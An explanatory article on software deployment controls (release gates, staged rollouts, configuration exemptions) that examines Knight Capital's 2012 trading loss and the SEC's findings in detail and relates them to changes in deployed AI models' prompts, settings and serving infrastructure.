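# Knight Capital 2012 and CrowdStrike 2024: deployment-control failures and what they mean for AI model releases

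## What is a deployment control, and what counts as a model release?

A deployment control is any rule, check or automated mechanism that governs how a change to a program, or to the data it reads, reaches the computers people depend on. Two failures of such controls did unusual damage. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after new code had missed one of its eight servers, and in July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Companies that develop AI models have a similar problem. They keep changing models that people already use, in several different ways, and a change that looks small can alter how a model behaves for everyone at once.

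Changes cause many of the problems in large computer systems. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software safely, reports that most of the company's incidents follow a push of new code or configuration. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud service Azure, likewise names change as the primary cause of reliability problems there, apart from small, common hardware failures.

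### One change on its way to users

AWS (2021) is an article by Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, which submitted it to NIST, the US standards agency. The article describes in detail how a typical team works and presents the controls in the order in which they act. It is not an independent check of how closely every team follows the routine.

Suppose a developer rewrites a few lines of a service that takes customers' orders. A colleague must read and approve the change before it can go any further, a step called code review. At AWS, this is the last time a person must look at the change, because every later step is automated. The reviewer therefore checks not only that the code is correct, but also that it has enough tests, that existing monitoring will cover it, and that the team can easily undo it later. A "pipeline", a chain of automated steps, then carries the change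 forward and blocks any code that nobody has reviewed.

The pipeline then compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of it against simulated versions of the services it calls. Next, it installs the change in a series of pre-production environments, copies of the service that no customer uses, where integration tests call the real interfaces of the whole system. The last of these copies, which AWS calls gamma, resembles the live service as closely as possible, including its alarms.

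Review and testing both work here as release gates. A release gate is a check that stops a change from going live unless the change passes. If a failed test only sends an e-mail and the change still reaches users, the test provides information but is not a release gate.

Some defects will get through testing, since test environments differ from the live one and no set of tests covers every situation. A staged rollout therefore releases the change to successively larger groups, with a check before each expansion. The first small group is called the canary, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas. At AWS the canary is a single machine, or some other small unit, which typically handles at most ten per cent of the requests in its area. The first full wave then covers one region with little traffic, to limit the harm if the change is bad. The second covers a region with heavy traffic,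 where customers will very probably use all the new code. The change then goes to several regions in parallel, in Liguori's example to three, then to as many as 12, then to the rest. Other companies use other names for the groups. *Windows resiliency* (Cable, 2024), a Microsoft post for administrators, recommends "deployment rings".

Bake time is the wait between two stages of a rollout, during which the team or its monitoring gathers data on the change. Some faults surface slowly, especially when few people are using the service, and a pipeline that moved on immediately could spread them to many regions before anyone noticed them in the first. Microsoft gives another reason to wait: different customers use a service at different hours, such as office workers in the morning and gamers in the evening. A typical AWS pipeline waits at least one hour after each canary stage, at least 12 hours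 after the first region and at least two to four hours after each later wave. It can also require a minimum amount of evidence, such as 100 requests of a particular kind, before the wait ends. On the default settings, a change takes four or five business days to reach every region.

Throughout, monitoring checks the live service's share of failed requests, response time, and processor load against set limits. If any of these crosses its limit during a deployment, the pipeline starts a rollback, which returns the live system to its earlier version. According to Liguori, the rollback is often under way before the engineer on call has begun to look at the problem. The canary needs separate measurements because a fault that affects only a tenth of the traffic may be too small to trigger the alarm for the whole service.

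A halt control is an automatic or manual mechanism that stops a live system when it misbehaves. Unlike a rollback, which returns users to the old version, a halt leaves them with less than before, or nothing. A mild form of halt control is the feature flag, a setting that turns one function of a program on or off. AWS points out that an operator can use one to switch off a faulty new function without rolling anything back. A drastic form would be a switch that cut off every order leaving a trading firm. Stopping a rollout, which Microsoft advises as soon as a health check shows a problem, is not a halt in this sense. It keeps a bad change from spreading, but the machines that already have the change go on running it until somebody repairs them or turns them off.

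### Changes that go round the gate

The service in the example runs code, but it also reads data such as price lists, request limits and feature flags. A configuration update changes the data or settings a program reads, rather than its code. CrowdStrike calls its version a content update. Microsoft says configuration updates usually affect a system less dramatically than new code but are never free of risk, because a new value can trigger a defect that has long been in the code or send the program down a path it has never taken. Engineers can easily overlook this risk. AWS therefore sends configuration through a separate pipeline, with the same staged release and automatic rollback as application code.

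Some companies let changes reach production without passing a release gate. Gate coverage is the share of changes, or of routes to production, that must pass a given gate. Suppose an online ticket shop has one gate, an automatic test that blocks any change that breaks the payment page. In one month the shop makes 50 changes. Forty are new code, which must pass the test. Eight are configuration updates, which go straight to every server because the shop decided years ago that settings could not break anything. Two are urgent repairs that an engineer copies onto the servers by hand. The gate covers 80 per cent of the changes but only one of the three routes.

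The shop's treatment of settings is a release-type exemption, which is a rule or habit that lets one category of change skip a gate that other categories must pass. Suppose one of the eight updates leaves the booking fee blank and the payment page cannot handle a blank. The page fails on all servers at once, although the test would have found the fault in a minute. The 80 per cent figure would have given the owner little warning, because it counts changes without measuring how many customers each one can affect.

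Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had this kind of gap. It released software in phases with health checks, but certain configuration changes spread across its whole network almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) reports that two such changes, meant to improve security or detect bots, led to outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. The first disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the second affected roughly 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare then decided to roll out configuration in phases, as it did with software. It has since declared this work complete and says the new process would have prevented both outages, which is plausible given how the faults spread.

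An exemption can be justified. If a security fix takes five days to reach everyone, some customers stay exposed for five days. AWS and Microsoft handle this differently. At AWS, an urgent change still goes through every step, but with shorter bake times, review by very senior engineers, and people watching the deployment. This keeps gate coverage intact but provides less evidence that the change is safe. Microsoft can send a fix for an extremely critical vulnerability to all of Azure simultaneously, though it describes such exceptions as very rare. This is a true release-type exemption, and its safety depends on who may declare an emergency and how often they do.

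Coverage concerns what the rules require, but people may not follow them. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, requires auditors to test a control's design and operation separately. A control's design is effective if the control would prevent or detect the problem when carried out as written. Its operation is effective if the control works as designed and the people performing it have the necessary authority and skill. Tests of operation give more evidence the longer the period they cover, and a control can count as effective despite an occasional lapse. In the ticket shop, the exemption for settings is a design flaw, whereas developers who switch off the test for code changes every busy Friday cause an operating failure.

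### The layers of a deployed AI model

For deployment control, a model release is any change to what a developer serves to the users of an AI model, whether to the weights, system prompt, settings, safeguards, tools or serving software. This is broader than the everyday meaning, which is the launch of a new AI model under a new name. The output users see depends on at least seven layers, not just the trained model, and a developer can change each layer without changing the others.

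| Layer | What it is | How a change can alter behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that turn a prompt into an answer | Further training on one kind of task can shift the answers on others |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation with a model | One added line bears on every answer |
| Default settings | Values that apply unless the user picks others, such as how long the model reasons before answering | Less reasoning gives quicker and often weaker answers |
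| Safety classifiers | Separate models that scan requests and answers and block some of them | A looser threshold lets through answers that users could not get the day before |
| Tool access | What the model can operate, for instance a web search, a code runner or a mailbox | A model that could only write about a task can now carry it out |
| Request routing | The rules that decide which servers handle a request | Some users get a different set-up and have no way of seeing it |
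| Serving software | The programs that run the weights on computer chips and pick each next piece of text | A fault in the picking garbles the answers of a sound model |

Four of these layers have caused trouble at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has described the episodes itself. One episode concerns the system prompt of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that in April 2026 the company added a plain-English sentence telling the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more, and to write even less between steps. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. The company later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and found that the new sentence had caused a modest drop of 3 per cent on one test.

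A month earlier the company had lowered the default reasoning effort in the same product from high to medium to spare users long waits, then reversed the change after they complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Neither change applied to customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API. The same weights therefore behaved differently on the same day, depending on how a user accessed them.

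Routing and serving software are less visible. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that in August 2025 some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. In the same month, a faulty server setting made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic attributed the whole decline in quality to infrastructure faults.

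Much of this is configuration in the same sense as in the ticket shop example. Developers can edit a system prompt, lower a default, move a classifier's threshold or redirect requests without training a model, and such changes can go live quickly. They are also hard to detect with the usual monitoring. The alarms in Liguori's example respond to failed requests, delays and overloaded processors, so they would not detect a model that still answers promptly but gives worse answers than before.

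### Why Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Companies seldom publish the full story of a bad deployment, so outsiders usually have to rely on a short apology and guesswork. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures are better documented. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Knight and described the firm's missing controls in a public order. CrowdStrike published a first review within days of its crash and a longer technical analysis in August 2024. A regulator looks for breaches of its rules and may omit engineering details that broke none, while a company writing about its own mistake has customers and possible lawsuits in mind. Still, both records are detailed enough to trace a single change from the engineers who prepared it to the machines where it failed, and to identify the missing check.

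## What happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012?

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City, New Jersey. A market maker offers to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and makes its money from the difference. In 2011 and 2012, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Many of the orders came from small investors through their online brokers.

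For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, one of Knight's systems bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered. The fullest account is the settlement order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. But the SEC investigated for more than a year, and Knight's filings match the order on the main points.

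### The router and a function it no longer used

The system at fault was SMARS, an automatic high-speed router that sent orders to the stock market. It accounted for at least one per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. Other parts of Knight's platform passed SMARS a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy shares. SMARS found where shares were available and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues. Routers split orders because a single venue may not have enough shares on offer at a good price.

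SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg, which also sent out child orders. The SEC does not describe what Knight used it for, but it does describe a counter that added up the shares the child orders had bought or sold. When the total reached the size of the parent order, the counter stopped Power Peg from sending more.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still trigger it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This disconnected Power Peg from its stopping rule, and Knight did not retest it. The defect did no harm for seven years because no orders triggered Power Peg.

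To see what the counter did, suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares. The router sends out child orders for 100 shares each, seven a second, and every one is filled.

With the counter working, the total reaches 100 after the first child order, 200 after the second and 1,000 after the tenth. It then equals the parent order, so the router stops, about a second and a half after it began. The customer has 1,000 shares and Knight holds no extra shares.

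Without the counter, the router keeps sending child orders after the tenth, because nothing in the code compares the number of shares bought with the number the customer ordered. After one minute it has bought 42,000 shares, and after 45 minutes it has bought 1.89 million in 18,900 trades. The customer still gets 1,000 shares, and Knight has to pay for the other 1,889,000.

### One flag with two meanings

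The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to open its Retail Liquidity Program on 1 August. The one-year trial, which the SEC had approved on 3 July, was meant to draw small investors' orders to the exchange. Knight's business relied on such orders. Knight Capital Group's annual report for the year, *Form 10-K*, warned that the programme could take market share from the firm. Knight nevertheless prepared its systems, including new code for SMARS, so that its customers could take part.

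Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg in the router. Knight also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no marker attached to an order that determines which function the software runs. A "yes" had previously activated Power Peg, but was now meant to make the router handle the order under the new NYSE programme.

The plan depended on Knight deleting Power Peg from every server, so that "yes" could have only one meaning. If even one server kept the old code, it would treat the same order differently from the others, and nothing in the order would show the difference. A new flag would have avoided this danger, because a server without the new code would have had no old function for it to trigger. The SEC does not explain why Knight reused the old flag.

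### The server that a technician missed

Starting on Friday 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few SMARS servers at a time, on successive days. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers. Knight did not have a second technician review the work, and no written procedure required a review. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server still held Power Peg, and according to the SEC, nobody at Knight had noticed.

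Knight first described the installation differently. In a quarterly filing of 9 August, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), the firm linked the trouble to software it had installed "that day". The SEC's dates are more likely to be right, since its order followed a full investigation and Knight's filing came only eight days after the event. The two accounts may also refer to different moments. Knight copied the code over several days, but the NYSE programme did not start until 1 August, so real orders for it could not reach the new code before then. This limited what installing the code in stages could have revealed.

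### Ninety-seven e-mails before the open

The first signs came before regular trading began at 9:30 a.m. SMARS was processing orders from some customers that were eligible for the new programme but meant for the early session. At about 8:01 a.m., an internal Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff before the market opened.

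The SEC found that the missed server had caused these messages. They named a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier and believed it had just deleted, so anyone who knew the code and read one had reason to look for the server it came from. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the cause.

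The SEC does not explain why the early orders produced an error message while the orders at the opening produced millions of trades. It says only that the early orders were separate from the ones that caused the damage.

### The 45 minutes

Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight had received orders from brokers whose customers could take part in the NYSE programme. It intended to send these orders to the opening auction, in which an exchange matches waiting buyers and sellers at a single price. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth read the flag with its old meaning and started Power Peg.

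Without its counter, Power Peg sent child orders in rapid succession for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS, so the router kept trading for customers who already had their shares.

The defective code processed 212 parent orders. From these, SMARS sent millions of child orders, which led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That averages about 1.87 million shares and nearly 19,000 trades per parent order, and almost 1,500 trades a second overall. A press release that the SEC (2013) issued on the same day as its order gives the figure as more than 4 million orders, not trades. The SEC order's count of trades is safer to use, because a router can send many orders that are never filled.

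These trades left Knight with unwanted positions. It was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, meaning it owned shares it would have to sell. It was net short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. The positions totaled about $6.65 billion, while the whole firm's shareholders' equity at the end of 2011 was less than $1.5 billion.

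Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an internal account where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one was coming from. Knight left the search mainly to its technology team, which tried to identify the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market.

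### Why removing the new code made things worse

At some point in the search, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. A rollback is the usual first response, and it was a reasonable guess here because the firm had changed its software in the previous few days and the trouble had started on the first morning of use.

Knight's new code worked. When Knight removed it from the seven servers, orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so they triggered Power Peg on those servers too, as they had on the eighth since 9:30.

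| Moment | Seven servers | Eighth server | Effect of a "yes" flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 July | Power Peg | Power Peg | None in practice, because Knight no longer used the function |
| Market opening, 1 August | New code | Power Peg | Correct handling on seven servers, child orders without end on one |
| After Knight removed the new code | Power Peg | Power Peg | Child orders without end on all eight |

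The first and last rows show the same software on every server. Before the installation it was harmless because no orders had the flag set that activated Power Peg. The release had changed both the code on the servers and the meaning of the flag on incoming orders, but the rollback reversed only the code. To restore the earlier state, Knight would also have had to stop sending orders with the flag set.

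Copying the new code to the eighth server or taking that server off the network would have solved the problem. Either fix required Knight to know which server was at fault, and the 97 e-mails, which mentioned Power Peg, could have helped with that. Knight could have disconnected SMARS without a diagnosis, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and the SEC later faulted the firm for this.

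The SEC does not say when the rollback happened or how many of the 212 orders came before it, so it is impossible to work out how much of the loss the rollback caused. The SEC also does not describe how Knight finally stopped the router, only that the unwanted trading lasted about 45 minutes.

### How much Knight lost

Knight could not simply reverse the trades, because the other parties had agreed to them in good faith and exchanges cancel trades only in narrow circumstances. The NYSE reviewed trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Knight had to sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, at market prices.

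Prices had moved against Knight, largely because of its own trading. A firm that buys millions of shares in a few minutes drives up the price it pays, and the price falls back when the firm stops buying and starts to sell. The reverse happened in the stocks Knight had sold. The eventual loss was about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion in positions.

Published figures for the loss differ mainly because of when they were issued and what they include. On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had exited its whole position at a pre-tax loss of "approximately $440 million". Newspapers used that figure in their headlines, and it is still in use. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised the trading loss to $457.6 million and gave a total of $461.1 million with related costs. The annual report gave the same trading loss, but further legal and professional fees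 had raised the total to $468.1 million.

The SEC's "over $460 million" is between these later figures. Knight's trading loss alone was slightly less than that, so the SEC may have included some costs or rounded up. Knight replaced its $440 million estimate within three months, and there is no good reason to prefer it now. The later totals exclude a $143 million write-down of businesses and other assets that the event forced Knight to reassess. The firm had earned $187 million before tax in all of 2011.

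### The effect on other traders

Knight's erroneous orders helped move prices for other people trading the same stocks that morning. In 75 of the 154 stocks, according to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than 20 per cent of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. Shares in Wizzard Software, a small company, rose from $3.50 to above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Associated Press, 2012). Knight said on 2 August that the orders had not harmed its clients, which may be true of the customers whose orders set off the fault.

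Because of price moves like these, investors who bought a stock while Knight was also buying it paid too much, and those who sold it received more than they expected. The SEC does not estimate these losses or gains.

Some of the disturbance lasted longer than the 45 minutes. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) studies a glitch at a high-frequency market maker. The abstract does not name the firm, but the description fits Knight. Stocks in which the firm built up large long positions rose by about 4 per cent during the glitch, and those in which it built up large short positions fell by about as much. The stocks also became much less liquid, so they were harder to trade without moving the price. Prices and the gap between buying and selling quotes took a day to return to normal. Large institutions, such as funds, paid higher trading costs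 in these stocks for more than a week.

### The rescue and the merger

Knight's survival was in doubt within days. The firm said on 2 August that its brokerage subsidiaries still met their net capital requirements, the minimum of readily available money that regulators make a broker keep, but the SEC lists "significant net capital problems" among the consequences of the event. A market maker also needs other firms to trust that it will honour its trades, and Knight Capital Group (2012) later acknowledged that the loss had made customers and trading partners lose confidence in it and had led to a liquidity crisis. In a report Knight filed in August, its auditor wrote that the loss raised "substantial doubt" about whether the company could continue in business.

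On Monday 6 August, five days after the event, a group of investors put $400 million into Knight. According to Knight Capital Group's *Form 8-K* (2012), they included the investment firm Blackstone, the brokerages TD Ameritrade and Stifel, the investment banks Jefferies and Stephens, and Getco, an automated trading firm that competed with Knight. They bought preferred shares that could be exchanged for about 267 million ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Fees and other costs took about $40 million, leaving Knight with $359.5 million.

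The rescue heavily diluted existing shareholders, giving the new investors 73 per cent of the company, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*. The share price fell 23 per cent that day, to $3.11 in afternoon trading; it had been as high as $12 earlier in the quarter. With the new money in place, two large brokerages resumed sending orders to Knight, and its share of US trading recovered substantially over the following weeks.

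On 19 December 2012, Knight agreed to merge with Getco, after another trading firm, Virtu Financial, had also tried to buy it. Several shareholders sued, alleging that Knight's directors had accepted too low a price and had a conflict of interest because Getco had been one of the rescuers. The merger closed on 1 July 2013 and created KCG Holdings. In October 2013, the SEC published its settlement order with Knight's brokerage, by then a KCG subsidiary.

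## What did the SEC find wrong with Knight's controls?

The SEC charged Knight mainly with breaking the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 under the Securities Exchange Act, which the agency had adopted in November 2010. The case did not rest on the size of Knight's loss or on the faulty code as such. The rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. It makes them responsible for controlling the risk, because investors depend on them to reach the market and an error inside one firm can affect everyone trading there. The duty is the same whether an order comes from a customer or from the firm's own traders.

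A broker must set up, document and maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of its market access. The controls must systematically block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block erroneous orders, including those outside set price or size limits and those that look like duplicates. The firm must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

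The "reasonably designed" standard applies to the design of a firm's controls, so a firm can fall short of it even on a day when nothing goes wrong. The SEC dated Knight's violation from 14 July 2011, when brokers first had to comply, more than a year before Power Peg ran again.

### Where the controls stopped

The SEC's 2013 settlement order, *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, lists six violations of the rule. Knight had some control in nearly every area they cover, but those controls did not extend to the point where the damage happened.

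Knight's customer interface, its internal order management system and the system that filled some customers' orders inside the firm all had controls against erroneous orders before orders reached SMARS, Knight's order router. On 1 August these controls found no errors because the 212 parent orders were genuine. The errors arose inside SMARS, after the last check, and Knight had no adequate control on the orders leaving it. The SEC's example of a suitable control was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the comparison would have shown a mismatch as soon as SMARS tried to buy more than 1,000.

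Varma (2013), in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, thought this finding was unfair to programmers. He wrote that code that only other code can call would not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a program does not ask for the password again at every step. The analogy works for checks on incoming orders, but less well for child orders, which SMARS created itself and no earlier system could have checked.

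SMARS did cap prices. The limit price of a parent order, and so of its child orders, could not be more than 9.5 per cent above the best offer in the market for a purchase, or more than 9.5 per cent below the best bid for a sale. If the best offer was $20, the router could not bid above $21.90. But the cap did not limit quantity, so the router could keep buying at $20.10 without exceeding it. The cap also did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and that Knight intended for the opening auction, including all 212.

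Knight also had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count orders still waiting in the market. The unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account, known as the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit on its gross position (long and short positions added together). Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. Even at a hundredth of that pace, an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within a minute and a half.

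One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. For its overall positions, however, Knight relied mainly on a monitoring tool called PMON, which showed trades only after they had taken place. PMON sent no alerts and did not display the limits, so someone who saw $50 million in an account would have had to know that its limit was $2 million. On busy days, PMON lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but they could not use PMON to stop it.

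Knight had no written procedures for developing and deploying code for SMARS, one of its main routes to the market, although other groups at the firm had them. It also had no second review of deployments, no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and no written rule about testing unused code that remained on live servers. The SEC put these gaps in deployment and incident response under Rule 15c3-5's general duty to manage risk, since the provisions on erroneous orders and capital limits do not deal with software releases. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the order was informative because the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, and brokers could now see how much it covered.

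### Why Knight's own reviews missed the gaps

Before the rule took effect, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, the compliance department, together with business and technology staff, had largely inventoried existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. Knight assumed that these controls were sufficient, so the review could not identify missing ones. The assessment did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. Staff also recorded their reasoning too thinly for later reviewers to notice the omissions.

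In August 2011 Knight adopted written procedures for regular reviews. Senior business managers had to approve each one, and a compliance analyst checked the work twice a year. But staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that controls existed. The procedure meant to test whether the controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital limits or checks for duplicate orders, the two protections Knight most needed a year later.

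Knight's written description of its controls, which the rule also requires, was substantially incomplete. A September 2011 draft left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of Knight's orders. A January 2012 revision added that group but left out the Lead Market Making desk, which Knight added in July 2012. Reviewers therefore spent much of their time completing and correcting the document before they could evaluate it.

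Knight's Lead Market Making desk had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011. Knight had used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and on Monday morning the desk was still using it to generate automatic price quotes in the live market. Knight responded by confining the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist. These fixes were sensible, but they addressed only one system and one cause. Knight did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders, or whether anything would limit the loss if they did. In a statement published with the order, Daniel Hawke of the SEC said that brokers must ask these questions about every component of every system.

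In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule instead of stating that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that the chief executive believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake. The SEC still counted the certificate as a violation, because a firm can have processes that do not work. The certificate was also based on reviews that had never looked for missing controls, so correct wording would not have made it much more useful.

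### The penalty and the consultant

Knight agreed to pay a civil penalty of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it lost that morning. The SEC also censured the firm and ordered it to stop violating the market access rule and two short-selling rules. Knight had broken the last two because SMARS sent short sales without marking them and without arrangements to borrow the shares. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC called the violations willful, which in securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule.

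Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine how it developed software for all its critical systems, deployed code and responded to incidents, and how its order routers and capital limits worked. If the two could not agree on a recommendation, Knight had to accept the consultant's view. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and the consultant could take no other work from Knight for two years after the engagement ended. Within 180 days of the changes being in place, the consultant had to return and report on whether Knight was enforcing and auditing them.

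The Knight case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule. WilmerHale notes that exchanges, which police their own members, had already enforced it. Nasdaq did so against Jefferies in December 2011, and the Chicago Board Options Exchange did so against Woodmere Trading in September 2012.

### Would the missing checks have prevented the loss?

The SEC listed the rules that Knight had broken and also named measures that could have averted the event. These were a written procedure for a simple double-check of the deployment, a procedure that fed the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails into the firm's monitoring, and a rule that would have made Knight retest Power Peg when it moved the counter in 2005.

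Within two weeks of the SEC's order, John Allspaw, who worked in web operations, published an annotated copy on his blog, Kitchen Soap, in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He did not dispute the facts, but he objected that engineers were reading the order as an explanation of the accident when the SEC had written it to compare a firm's conduct with the rules. He argued that statements about what people failed to do describe events that did not happen, so they cannot explain why people acted as they did. The technician who missed the eighth server was presumably confident that he had finished. To prevent another mistake, a firm would need to know whether that confidence came from a dashboard, an alert or something in the deployment tool, and the order does not include that information. Allspaw also asked whether staff had received the e-mails before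 that day, whether they trusted them, and which signals made the team suspect the new code.

In 2019, another engineering blog, Surfing Complexity, made the same argument about incident reviews in general. Its post *The problem with counterfactuals* advises investigators to ask how an action made sense to the people who took it, rather than why they didn't do something else.

Allspaw's point is fair, but it weakens some of the SEC's suggestions more than others. The double-check holds up best because it required no foresight about Power Peg. Someone only had to check whether all eight servers held the same files, and parts of Knight already had written deployment procedures. The check could still have failed, since a colleague working from the same faulty list could have confirmed seven servers and signed off.

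The suggestion about the e-mails relies much more on hindsight. The SEC does not say how many automatic e-mails the group received on an ordinary morning, so it is unclear whether 97 was unusual. Someone who knew that Knight was deleting Power Peg that week could also have taken "Power Peg disabled" as good news. Knight would have had to guess beforehand that this message mattered in order to turn it into an alert.

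Retesting Power Peg in 2005 would have been the surest remedy but the hardest to think of, because Knight had stopped using the function two years earlier and had little reason to test it. If a retest had led Knight to repair the counter, Power Peg would have stopped once each customer's order was full, and the missed server would have done little harm. Deleting the code in 2003 would have been simpler, and the SEC noted that Knight had chosen to leave it in place. Allspaw responded by asking which of his readers could list every active and inactive path through their own programs.

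Allspaw also accused the SEC of outcome bias, or judging a decision by how it turned out. He argued that controls seem "reasonably designed" until an accident and unreasonable afterwards, and asked whether anyone would think Knight so imprudent if it had lost $1,000. This is the weaker part of his critique because, as a commenter, JC, replied, the SEC had required risk controls at the market gateway in 2010, well before the accident. Allspaw answered that the rule requires "appropriate" limits, and that ten trading firms would give ten opinions of what is appropriate. Firms might well disagree about the right figure, but the rule clearly required limits that could stop an order, and Knight's could not. Luck did play some part in who faced charges, since the SEC brought no case under the rule until a firm had nearly collapsed.

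Richard Cook, whom Allspaw quotes in the post, considered a fully objective review impossible because experiments show that people who know an outcome remain biased by it even after a warning. A regulator will find broken rules because it looks for them, and engineers will find what their ideas about accidents lead them to expect. Allspaw largely agreed, but still described the order as a case study in how not to review an incident (Allspaw, 2019). He also contrasted Knight with the New York Stock Exchange's 2015 trading halt when discussing sacrifice decisions, in which people give up one goal to protect a more important one. Knight's staff faced such a decision on 1 August, when they could have disconnected SMARS and given up the morning's business. The finding that the firm had given them no guidance on when to do this does not depend on hindsight about Power Peg, because any fault in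 the router could have called for the same decision.

### A second technician or a script

Many software engineers thought the SEC had asked for the wrong remedy when it suggested having a second person check the first one's work. In *Knightmare*, Seven (2014) argued that any deployment that depends on people reading and following instructions is prone to error, because the instructions may be wrong, or people may misread them or carry them out incorrectly. He believed that a fully automated system for configuration, deployment and testing would have avoided the disaster. His account is widely known but not always reliable. For example, he writes that Knight went bankrupt in 45 minutes, but investors rescued it.

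Several readers who left comments were less sure. One had nearly 20 years' experience of this kind of work, and his employer at the time was both a customer and a competitor of Knight. He wrote that automation is only as good as the knowledge of the people who set it up, and that a team that has forgotten about an old function will not program a machine to look for it. He thought automation was most useful for validation, which is tedious and tends to be skimped on. Another reader proposed removing Power Peg everywhere and verifying that it was gone before installing the new function. If Knight had then missed a server in one round, the other round would probably have removed the old code.

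Seven is probably right that automation would have prevented the mistake itself, since a script copying files to eight servers does not get tired and skip one. But if the script's list omits a server, it will miss that server every time and still report success. The stronger safeguard is a separate automatic check that finds every server able to receive live orders and compares the software on each. It does the second technician's job without relying on anyone to remember it.

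Automation might also have made the morning worse. If Knight had used a pipeline like the one at AWS, which starts a rollback when an alarm goes off, the 9:30 alarms would have made it remove the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, and Power Peg would have been running on all eight within minutes. Knight's staff took the same step by hand, more slowly. Some of Seven's readers therefore cared less about deployment than about having a button to stop all trading.

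### What trading rules came to require

In March 2013, seven months before the Knight order, the SEC proposed broader rules on trading technology. It adopted them in November 2014 as Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI. They require comprehensive policies and procedures for certain technological systems, with testing and review. WilmerHale saw a resemblance between the proposal and several of the findings against Knight, including those on deployment and unused code. The adopted regulation applies mainly to exchanges, other self-regulatory bodies and alternative trading systems, which are private venues that match buyers and sellers. It does not cover a broker's trading algorithms, so it would not have applied to Knight's router. The SEC said it might consider extending the rules to brokers later. On the blog Kitchen Soap, Allspaw noted that the regulation ran to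 almost 400 pages and asked whether regulation was the best way to make such systems safer.

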